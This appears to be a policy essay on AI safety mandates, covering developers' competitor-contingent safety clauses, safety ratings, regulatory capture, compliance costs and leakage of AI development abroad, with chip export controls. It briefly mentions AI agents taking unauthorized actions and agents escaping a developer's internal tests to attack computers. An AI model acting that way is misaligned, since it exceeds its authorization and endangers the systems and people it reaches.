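Both companies have also weakened written promises. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI. In May 2025, Anthropic changed its stricter security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, about a week before releasing the first model under that standard. Competition may have had little to do with that change, since Anthropic could have found that it couldn't meet the original standard in time.

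Anthropic made the largest retreat in February 2026, when its new safety policy dropped a promise to stop training models that crossed certain danger thresholds without adequate safeguards. The company argued that if one developer paused while careless ones carried on, that "could result in a world that is less safe", according to PC Gamer. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic will now hold back dangerous AI only for as long as it believes it has "a significant lead".

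In June 2026 Anthropic called for leading developers to slow down together but declined to pause alone. According to Quartz (2026), it said a credible slowdown would need several well-funded labs in several countries to stop on the same terms and check on one another, and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous". Four days later it released Fable 5, which topped every major benchmark, according to The Next Web.

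A company could act this way while caring a great deal about the public, though critics can call it hypocrisy. The commenter on StanislavKrym's post who mentioned OpenAI's lost time also illustrates the reasoning with numbers. Suppose Anthropic believes that powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic gets there first and a 60% chance if anyone else does. By its own estimate, stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. The argument is valid if the two numbers are right, but every developer has reasons to think the outcome would be best if it got there first. If all five large American developers think this, none of them stops, even though at least four are wrong.

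Corporate-purpose reform cannot remove the worry that stopping would hand the lead to a rival, because a director with a perfect duty to the public would share it. An industry-wide mandate could remove that worry about domestic rivals, since they would have to stop too.

Anthropic's delay in November fits this pattern less well. Leads among American developers are short, and Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter. A company that held back only when it had a comfortable lead would probably have continued training. The delay therefore suggests that Anthropic gives outsiders' safety some weight even under pressure, enough to delay one training run by six weeks, though whether it would accept a six-month delay is unknown.

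### Clauses that let a developer match its rivals

In several safety policies, developers state in advance what they would change in response to a competitor's behaviour. They revise these policies often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Policy | What would change the developer's safeguards | Conditions on relaxing them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival reaches a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
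| Google, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | None stated |
| Meta, February 2025 | No rival clause, but it counts only catastrophes that its model would "uniquely" make possible | None stated |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm and announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
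| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | It keeps some safeguards whatever its rivals do |

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a much narrower exception. It allowed the company to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless development of AI. By October 2024, the policy allowed the company to loosen them in response to an ordinary competitor.

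Clauses that make a developer's safeguards depend on what rivals do are unusually direct evidence that competition is what keeps developers from holding back. Executives can give speeches without committing the company to anything, but staff, regulators and critics can read in a written policy when the company will do less, and California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Both mission-bound and ordinary companies have written such clauses, which suggests that changing a developer's legal form doesn't remove the competitive pressure.

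But the clauses describe more than one kind of pressure. Suppose a rival has already released a model that helps people make biological weapons. Safeguards on a second model then prevent less harm, because anyone who wants that help can get it from the rival. In the running model, h falls, perhaps from 5 to 1, while s stays the same. Even a charity with no interest in market share might relax its safeguards for that reason. Anthropic relied on this argument in its 2024 clause, saying that its own addition to the risk would be small. Meta's test is similar, because once a rival's model makes a catastrophe possible, Meta's model is no longer unique in doing so.

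Anthropic's 2026 condition is better evidence of competition. Anthropic could lose its lead without any rival releasing anything dangerous, and its own safeguards could still prevent as much harm as before. Losing the lead would instead change how much a delay would cost the company, or how likely it is that a less careful developer will reach the same capabilities first.

A developer can respectably say that it will lower its safeguards if a reckless rival leaves it no choice, but it would never publish a policy of lowering them when shareholders complain, even if it expected to do so. The absence of such a clause is therefore almost no evidence about whether shareholders are an obstacle. Even without a clause permitting it to lower its safeguards, a company can rewrite its policy when the pressure comes.

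According to its amended prospectus, Anthropic "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress attributable to AI, which would trigger additional safety requirements. If that happens while OpenAI or Google is just as advanced, outsiders will see whether Anthropic applies the requirements in full, revises them or decides that the definition doesn't apply.

### Safety ratings by corporate form

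Independent ratings offer a broader but rougher comparison. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has experts grade developers' safety practices. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores developers' risk management out of 100%.

| Developer | Legal form in 2025 | Institute's grade, July 2025 | Institute's grade, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
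| Anthropic | PBC | C+ | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | Company under nonprofit control; its for-profit arm became a PBC in October | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary corporation | C− | C | 20% |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | D | D | 22% |
| xAI | Ordinary corporation | D | D | 18% |

The two mission-bound developers took the top two places in all three rankings, but with only five companies this is weak evidence. If legal form made no difference and the order were random, these two would still take the top two places in a given ranking one time in ten. The three rankings are also not independent, since they largely assess the same published policies.

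The result is also partly circular, because the institute includes corporate structure in its assessment. A company can score better for having a public purpose even if it behaves no differently. The ratings were a poor measure of conduct too, since agents from both of the top-rated companies took unauthorized actions in the summer of 2026.

OpenAI's new form was only about five weeks old when the December grades came out, so it can't account for the company's small improvement. xAI's grades don't allow a before-and-after comparison either, because the company gave up its benefit status in May 2024, seven months before the institute published its first grades in December 2024. xAI's first grade was a D−, and it had risen to a D by the following summer.

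Google DeepMind is the most informative company in the table because it has cautious founders but no mission-bound legal form. Its founders worried about the dangers of advanced AI long before they sold the company to Google in 2014, and for years they sought a legal structure that would give them more independence. Google ended those talks in 2021. On the institute's numerical scale, where a C is 2 points, DeepMind scored 2.08 in December, compared with 2.31 for OpenAI, which is mission-bound, and 1.17 for xAI, which is not. DeepMind's score was much closer to OpenAI's, which suggests that who founded a company matters at least as much as its legal form.

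## Do safety mandates entrench the largest companies?

Developers face competitive pressure whether or not they have a public mission, which strengthens the case for a common rule. But the companies it would cover will also help write it, and a rule that stops a reckless rival from overtaking them might also stop every other rival.

If Congress required six months of testing before each release, a developer with $50 billion in revenue could keep selling its existing models while it waited. A start-up with one model and five months' cash would go bankrupt or sell itself to the large developer. The large developer would also supply the regulator with experts and hire its officials when they left. After a few years the law might protect the large developer's market share more than it protected the public, and politicians would hesitate to repeal it because it was called a safety law.

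The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) compares the danger of entrenching the largest AI companies to the history of American airlines, whose regulator approved no new major carrier in 40 years. People who favour regulation worry about it too. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants the government to regulate AI without leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

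### Why an industry might want regulation

The economist George Stigler turned this suspicion into a theory in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He reasoned that the government has a power no company has, the power to coerce people, and that an industry with political influence can ask the government to use it to give the industry money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices.

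If the favour were money, new companies would enter the industry to collect it until little was left for each. An industry that can keep newcomers out doesn't have to share what it gains. Stigler's main example was a limit on oil imports that cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although refiners would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. He thought voters would have rejected the limit in a direct vote, but they elect representatives to decide many questions at once, and few voters follow the one about oil.

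A rule that protects established companies can look like a safety measure. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railways. Stigler found that weight limits across the country were higher where trucks competed less with trains, but also where the roads were better, so protecting the railways was not the only motive.

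People now call Stigler's theory regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese say in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that his article never used the phrase. An essay in ProMarket argues that Stigler overclaimed by saying industries acquire regulation "as a rule". Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder version from the economist Sam Peltzman, in which a rule can make people safer and still hurt small companies more than large ones. His examples are drug testing and the banking rules that followed the 2008 crisis. This version fits AI best because it doesn't require anyone to have acted in bad faith.

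### How a standard can raise rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a company can profit from a rule it must also obey. A company that tries to ruin its rivals with low prices loses money first and may never earn it back. Raising rivals' costs pays at once, even if none of them goes out of business. A mandatory product standard can raise those costs while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

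In a hypothetical market, one large developer and many small ones sell the same AI service. For each $1 increase in the unit price, the small developers together supply 3 million more units and customers buy 1 million fewer. A new rule adds $4 a unit to the small developers' costs. At the old price they would supply 12 million fewer units, so the price rises. If the large developer keeps its sales constant, the price settles $3 higher, because at that price the small developers restore 9 million of those units and customers buy 3 million fewer. The large developer gains if the rule adds less than $3 a unit to its costs.

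If customers could switch to an equally good product, such as a free model that anyone can download, the developer could not raise its price and would gain nothing from the rule. A developer using this strategy would therefore also want the law to restrict free models, much as Stigler's butter producers wanted to suppress margarine.

An industry-wide rule can put large rivals at a disadvantage too. Salop and Scheffman cite an industry-wide wage contract that did more harm to companies that relied on labor than to the dominant companies, which relied on machinery. A cap on computing power would similarly do the most harm to the developer with the most data centers.

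### A $20 million compliance bill

Suppose a mandate costs every developer $20 million a year in tests, auditors and lawyers. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, and 20% for one that takes in $100 million. The smaller company might stop developing AI or never start.

Compliance costs matter less to a company trying to reach the frontier. If one training run costs $1 billion, compliance adds 2%. The price of training already keeps nearly everyone out. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) quotes an economist at a think tank who said that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" to billion-dollar training runs.

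A compulsory wait could hurt start-ups more than the paperwork. A start-up that spends $30 million a month and has nothing to sell until its first model is approved would spend $180 million during a six-month wait. A large developer might lose far more in total, but it has income from other products.

Counting entrenchment as a benefit would be unwise. Keeping companies out might make restraint easier, since more competitors generally increase the danger in the race models. But customers would pay higher prices, and a few rich companies could more easily work together to weaken the rule later.

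Size thresholds remove much of the burden from small companies. The $500 million revenue threshold in the California and New York laws, for example, would spare the $100 million company most of the compliance cost. But if a company earns a 10% profit on its sales and crossing the threshold adds $20 million in costs, its profit drops from $50 million to $30 million. It doesn't get back to $50 million until its revenue reaches $700 million, so some owners would rather stay small. France has unusually many companies with 49 employees because a number of its labour rules begin at 50. Lawmakers can soften this effect by phasing the duties in. The effect is also unlikely to hold back a would-be frontier developer, which hopes to earn many times the threshold.

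A threshold can also exempt dangerous models. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 next year and fall below both states' computing thresholds soon afterward. A small company that specialises in biology might also build a model more dangerous than a general chatbot at a fraction of the cost. One answer is to give every model a short, cheap screening test and apply the full duties only to those that do badly.

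### What common rules did to other markets

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European privacy law enforced since May 2018, has given researchers an unusually good chance to measure this effect. In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the vendors that websites use to show advertisements, host videos or count visitors. Throughout 2018, they browsed more than 27,000 popular sites as if from France and recorded which vendors each site used.

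A week after enforcement began, the sites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%. Market concentration had risen by 17%, because sites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, especially Google and Facebook. Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of the year, but concentration in advertising, which rose by 25.3% at first, was still 6.3% higher.

The figures for the first week are the most reliable. Websites had been using more vendors for years, and the researchers had no clean comparison group, so it is hard to know what would have happened by December without the law. Regulators also issued few fines in 2018, and some sites may have gone back to their old vendors when they noticed this. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that Google gained market share while most vendors lost it.

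Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred large vendors because they seemed less likely to get the sites into legal trouble. This may have mattered more than the vendors' own compliance costs. An AI law that made hospitals liable for the models they bought could have the same effect, because hospitals would then choose famous developers. The effect should be smaller if the law put the duties on developers and gave every approved model the same legal standing.

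Common standards helped newcomers in the American telephone industry. AT&T, which ran most of the network, used to forbid customers to connect other companies' equipment, saying that it could damage the network. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) struck down that ban in 1968, but AT&T then required customers who connected such equipment to rent a protective device from it. In 1975 the FCC began replacing this requirement with published technical standards. Any manufacturer could sell equipment that met them, and customers were soon buying telephones and answering machines from many companies. Much of this change came from ending AT&T's restrictions, but newcomers also met the safety standard easily enough once AT&T no longer controlled it.

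Political influence doesn't always favour the largest companies either. Under the oil quotas that Stigler described, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8%.

### What AI companies have lobbied for

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from government, universities and think tanks in early 2024, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most feared that the industry would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of them thought developers weren't yet trying this because they hadn't built successful businesses from their products. That reason no longer applies, because Anthropic and OpenAI now sell AI on a huge scale.

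In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said that companies influence officials by shaping which problems they discuss, and in 13 they mentioned direct lobbying. They described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by raising its computing threshold and widening its exemption for open-source models. Two cited Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the start-up Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. Small companies can therefore influence safety laws too, and they can do so by seeking exemptions meant to protect competition.

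*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found 249 instances of capture tactics in 100 news articles. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that it conflicts with the national interest. A company that wanted strict rules to keep out rivals would hardly argue this way. The study doesn't measure how often the tactics work, and journalists may write more about companies that resist rules than about those that request them.

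Developers have taken mixed positions on particular laws. OpenAI opposed SB 53 but later asked California to extend it. Anthropic supported transparency laws like it, but its draft federal bill, which leaked in October, would have overridden some state AI laws, according to Bot Mutiny. Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, Merchant (2026) considered the possibility that the company was sincerely trying to let the government prevent the worst cases, but called the bill "a bad joke". Within days of the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

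The industry also spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not be spent on elections.

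The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

This spending is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole industry wants regulation as a barrier to entry. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in start-ups, so they would expect to lose from such a barrier. But Brockman is OpenAI's president, so he had a financial reason to support strict rules if they would entrench the company. He helped fund the opposition to them instead. Anthropic's spending is harder to interpret, because a company would back stronger safeguards whether it believed in them or expected them to hurt its rivals more than itself.

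### Evidence of a company's motives

A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their existing practices written into law, because this costs them little and forces competitors up to the same level. Following a rule before it becomes law therefore isn't necessarily a sign of good faith. A company's response to duties it doesn't yet meet, and to provisions that would help its rivals comply, is more revealing.

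| Evidence | If the company wants a weak rule | If it wants to exclude rivals | If it supports the rule sincerely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costly duties it does not yet meet | Opposes them | Opposes them unless rivals would suffer more | Accepts them |
| Duties it already meets | Wants to keep them voluntary | Wants them for everyone, however small the risk | Wants them wherever the risk is serious |
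| Exemptions for small, low-risk developers | Tries to qualify | Opposes them | Accepts them |
| Free testing for small developers | Has little reason to care | Opposes it | Supports it |
| Private drafts | Weaker than its public statements | Hardest on its rivals' way of doing business | Match its public statements |

SB 53 exempts start-ups from its heaviest duties, so by this test Anthropic's support for it doesn't look like an attempt to exclude them. That support isn't strong evidence of sincerity, though, because Anthropic already published a safety framework. The October draft looks more like an attempt to keep the rule weak, because it was narrower than what Amodei had proposed in public.

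Amodei's later proposal to limit the pace of development would bind Anthropic too. Lobbying for a bill with such a limit would be good evidence of sincerity, but a leading company also stands to gain from a rule that keeps developers in their current order, so the same request would be more convincing from a developer that had fallen behind.

### Ways to protect competition and the rule

Limiting the heaviest duties to the largest developers is the most direct answer to the objection. It reduces compliance costs for smaller developers, but it doesn't address dangerous models that are cheap to build or large companies' influence over the rule itself.

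Regulators need advice from people who don't depend on the companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that officials who know they lack expertise turn to experts, who often work for the dominant companies. Universities are only a partial alternative. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point received money from big technology companies or worked for them. It also found that 5 of the 17 people who wrote a well-known call for evidence-based AI policy, including a vice president at Meta, did not disclose their commercial affiliations in it. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding, along with stronger transparency and ethics requirements. Researchers also need access to technology companies' data, which *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) says the companies restrict.

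Public testing would make compliance cheaper for small developers and give the government its own expertise. If testing cost $20 million for each of ten developers and their combined revenue were $200 billion, a levy of 0.1% of revenue would cover the $200 million total. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would pay $50 million, and one with $100 million would pay $100,000. The testing agency would then depend on a few large companies for most of its money, as Washington Mutual's regulator partly did, so Congress would have to guarantee its budget even if one of them shrank or left.

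Open standards would let any developer see what it had to achieve, as the FCC's standards did for telephone makers. But developers could train their models to pass a published test, and some tests for biological weapons are too dangerous to publish in full. The regulator could instead publish the required result and the general method but keep the questions secret, provided it gave every developer the same access.

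Groups outside the AI industry might also try to capture a regulator. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that AI could threaten the incomes of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, and that these groups might press a central regulator to protect them. A legal mandate covering only catastrophic risks would give them fewer grounds for seeking that protection.

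### Whether a public purpose avoids the problem

Corporate-purpose reform avoids part of this problem. Becoming a PBC costs a start-up very little, and a duty to consider the public has no technical rulebook that large competitors can shape in their favour. The danger would grow if the government had to approve each company's structure, because it could then turn newcomers away.

Under corporate-purpose reform, each company's managers would judge for themselves whether they were serving the public. Outside directors depend on managers for information, much as regulators depend on the industry. But a regulator's draft rule is usually open to public comment, and companies or citizens can often challenge the final version in court, while a board can change its view of the mission in a private meeting. Anthropic promised to revise its bill because someone leaked it, and critics of a board's decision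 may never get the chance to press for changes.

Leaders who think humanity is safer if they build powerful AI first may also sincerely see rules that hold back their rivals as part of their mission. A duty to the public would give them no reason to stop lobbying for such rules, and might even seem to require it. A purpose law could at least make each developer publish the bills it drafts, the changes it requests and the board's reasons for them. Outsiders could then check whether the rules it asked for would burden the company itself.

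## Do domestic mandates move development abroad?

Congress could make OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX all wait six months, so that none of them lost customers to another. But it could not make Moonshot, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, wait too, so the American companies could still lose customers to Moonshot.

A domestic mandate could shift dangerous work to other countries in three ways. Developers might move their laboratories, or their researchers might take jobs overseas. Customers might switch to foreign models. Foreign laboratories might also catch up while American ones wait.

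### The leakage rate

Leakage is the share of a domestic reduction in risky activity that is offset by an increase abroad:

leakage rate = increase abroad ÷ reduction at home

Suppose a mandate prevents 100 large training runs without adequate safeguards at home but causes 20 more abroad. The leakage rate is 20%, and the net cut is 80 runs. If each foreign run is twice as dangerous, perhaps because foreign safeguards are weaker, those 20 runs count as 40, and the net cut is equivalent to 60 domestic runs.

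If a foreign unit is d times as dangerous as a domestic one, a domestic cut of R reduces the world's risk by

R × (1 − d × leakage rate)

The mandate backfires when the leakage rate exceeds 1/d, where d is how dangerous a foreign unit is relative to a domestic one. If d is 2, the threshold is 50%. At 60% leakage, for example, cutting 100 units at home adds 60 abroad, which are as dangerous as 120 domestic units. If foreign and domestic units are equally dangerous, the threshold is 100%.

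A mandate can stop being worthwhile before it backfires. In the running example, waiting costs a company $2 billion when its domestic rivals wait too, and prevents $5 billion of harm. With d at 2, leakage of 20% reduces the benefit to $3 billion, and leakage of 30% reduces it to $2 billion, which equals the cost.

Only foreign activity that the mandate causes counts as leakage. If Moonshot would have trained the same model at the same time anyway, there is no leakage, even though Moonshot is now closer to the American developers. Their smaller lead may still matter a great deal to people who care which country builds the most powerful AI first. Catching up becomes leakage if the American delay speeds up the foreign company's work, for example by sending it customers whose payments fund a bigger training run.

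### What climate policy suggests

Economists have long studied the same problem with carbon, since a European carbon price might only move steelmaking elsewhere. Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?*, pooled 25 studies, most of them simulations, of leakage, the share of a domestic emissions cut that is offset by increases abroad. Typical estimates ranged from 5% to 25%, with an average of 14%. In Babiker (2005), *Climate Change Policy, Market Structure, and Carbon Leakage*, leakage reached 130% in one simulation, which means the policy raised global emissions.

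Studies of what happened in practice also disagree. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had caused leakage in manufacturing. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012) found that countries with targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, cut their own emissions by about 7%, but the emissions caused by everything they consumed, including imports, did not fall.

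The estimates depend on how easily buyers can replace a domestic product with a foreign one, how many countries join the policy and how strict it is. Babiker's highest figure depends on assuming that goods from different countries are interchangeable and that large plants are cheaper to run. Under those assumptions, whole industries move. In Europe the carbon price was low for years and factories received many permits free, so the lack of leakage there is weak evidence of what would happen under a strict rule.

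Some leakage happens even if no factory moves. When Europe burns less oil, the price falls and other countries burn more. Similarly, if American developers bought fewer AI chips, the price could fall and others could buy more.

AI resembles steel in some ways, but AI customers can switch models in an afternoon and pay nothing for shipping, which should increase leakage. The shortage of advanced chips and experienced researchers should reduce it. Nobody can yet measure which effect is larger, because AI has no standard unit comparable to a tonne of carbon.

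### How far behind foreign developers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured each open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when the company released its weights on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, which was still the smallest lag of any open-weight model. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, launched in mid-November, may be closer to the frontier. Alibaba said it rivalled OpenAI's and Anthropic's models but did not release its weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

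Other estimates differ by several months. The research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. In April, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, was about eight months behind. *How far behind are open models?* helps explain the disagreement. It found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

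The last column of the table assumes that American developers stand still for six months while foreign ones keep their present pace.

| Estimate | Lag behind the frontier | After a six-month American wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | Foreign lead of 3 months |
| Epoch AI, open-weight average | 4 months | Foreign lead of 2 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | American lead of 2 months |
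| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8 to 10 months | American lead of 2 to 4 months |

The last column probably overstates foreign developers' strength, because some of them train their models on the answers of more capable American models, a method called distillation. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). If American models stopped improving, Chinese developers would soon have nothing better to copy. They could catch up quickly and then find it much harder to pull ahead.

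Raschka notes that American developers may also have better models that they haven't released. If a mandate delayed only releases, foreign developers could catch up with the released American models while American developers kept their lead in unreleased ones.

A gap in test scores is harder to interpret than a gap in time. The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at around 3%. On the index Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 8% below Claude Fable 5.2, which corresponded to a lag of three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a more concrete comparison: it estimates a lag of 4.4 months, which means that closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long. If a closed model could handle a 12-hour task, an open model could handle one of about seven hours.

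The gap may be larger for dangerous skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government testing offices, found that Kimi K3, Moonshot's July model, was significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. But its safeguards did not block requests for help with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above Kimi K3's 33%.

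Setting d above 1 therefore seems reasonable for open-weight models. Users can strip out the safeguards, and nobody can recall the weights.

### Whether users and developers have moved

The US government's restrictions in June 2026 offer some evidence about customers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* that while Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable, Sakana AI in Tokyo and 360 Security in Beijing launched models that they presented as alternatives. Both launched about two weeks into the ban, so they had probably started building the models before it began. The ban gave them potential customers, but it can't have caused much of the development.

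Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* describes users who began to consider open models because Washington could cut off access to a closed one. It also reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. The restrictions began only on June 12, so they can't explain most of that fall. Price is a more likely cause. Chan and O'Brien (2026), in *Cheaper, open and intelligent*, attribute the growing popularity of Chinese models in the US to their affordability and efficiency.

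A sudden ban on a model already in use is also a harsher test than a six-month delay, during which customers could keep using their existing models.

Italy provides a cleaner test of how users react to losing a model. When its privacy regulator got ChatGPT blocked in 2023, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the output of programmers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe on the code-sharing site GitHub. Italian output fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks also rose. This suggests that customers will quickly get around a national rule when a better product is easy to reach.

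Developers have threatened to leave over regulation more often than they have left. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU in 2024 but did not move its laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco under SB 53, but that law burdens them so little that their staying is almost no evidence of how they would respond to a stricter one.

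Companies do move when rules threaten their access to investment or computing power. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, when American restrictions made both harder for Chinese companies to get.

A frontier developer that left the United States could lose access to chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many companies headquartered in the United States. An American developer that moved its headquarters to Singapore to avoid a safety law would give up that exemption.

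### China's own rules

China already regulates its AI developers. Since 2023, companies have had to submit many public AI services for a security assessment before launch. Those rules focus heavily on the content models produce for the public and exempt systems a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China, so they wouldn't cover a dangerous internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, call for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks but leave the details for later.

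On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering a system's whole life cycle, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). That month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that both governments have expressed concern about AI even as China closes the gap.

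If China enforced strict tests, both the leakage rate and d would fall, because its developers would have less freedom to take up risky work and would do it more carefully. A promise to write standards isn't yet enough reason to assume this will happen. But the Chinese government has its own networks to protect, and Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Hürriyet Daily News that if models as capable as Mythos are risky, China will not want them to be open either.

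### Tying the rule to the market

Lawmakers can reduce leakage by regulating the AI systems companies sell in a country instead of the ones they build there, as the EU's AI Act does. A developer that still wants European customers then can't avoid the rules by moving its laboratory, and foreign rivals have to meet the same standard. Climate policy takes a similar approach when it charges for the carbon in imports. In the studies Branger and Quirion pooled, such charges lowered average leakage from 14% to 6%.

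This power depends on how much a company values the market. Most large developers would accept costly tests to keep their American customers, but a company that sells mainly in China would not. Market rules also don't cover models that a foreign company uses only internally, even though agents that escaped from its tests could attack computers anywhere.

Open weights are the largest gap, because once Moonshot has posted a model online, an American can download it without buying anything from Moonshot. As with licensing, a law could reach businesses that use such a model much more easily than it could reach individuals. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The United States is instead relying on procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American open-weight models, according to *Washington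 Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Procurement bans can keep Chinese models out of government offices, but they do not stop criminals from downloading them.

### Restricting chips

Export controls are meant to slow foreign developers directly. The November rule closed a gap in earlier controls that had let Chinese companies use American chips in other countries' data centers without importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim was to treat remote access more like physical shipment.

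Early reports suggest that these measures can slow Chinese developers. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The chip rule could delay the model until 2027. Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas computing would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. If that halved its rate of progress, a six-month American wait would give Moonshot three months' progress at its current pace. On Raschka's estimate, that would bring it roughly level with American developers instead of three months ahead.

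These figures come from unnamed people familiar with the companies, and Moonshot's is a forecast that assumes a complete loss of access. Controls also give Chinese companies a stronger reason to smuggle chips, make their own and train models with less computing. Z.AI has since released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models about three times as large. Controls that delay Chinese developers by two years may also help China build a chip industry that Washington can't restrict.

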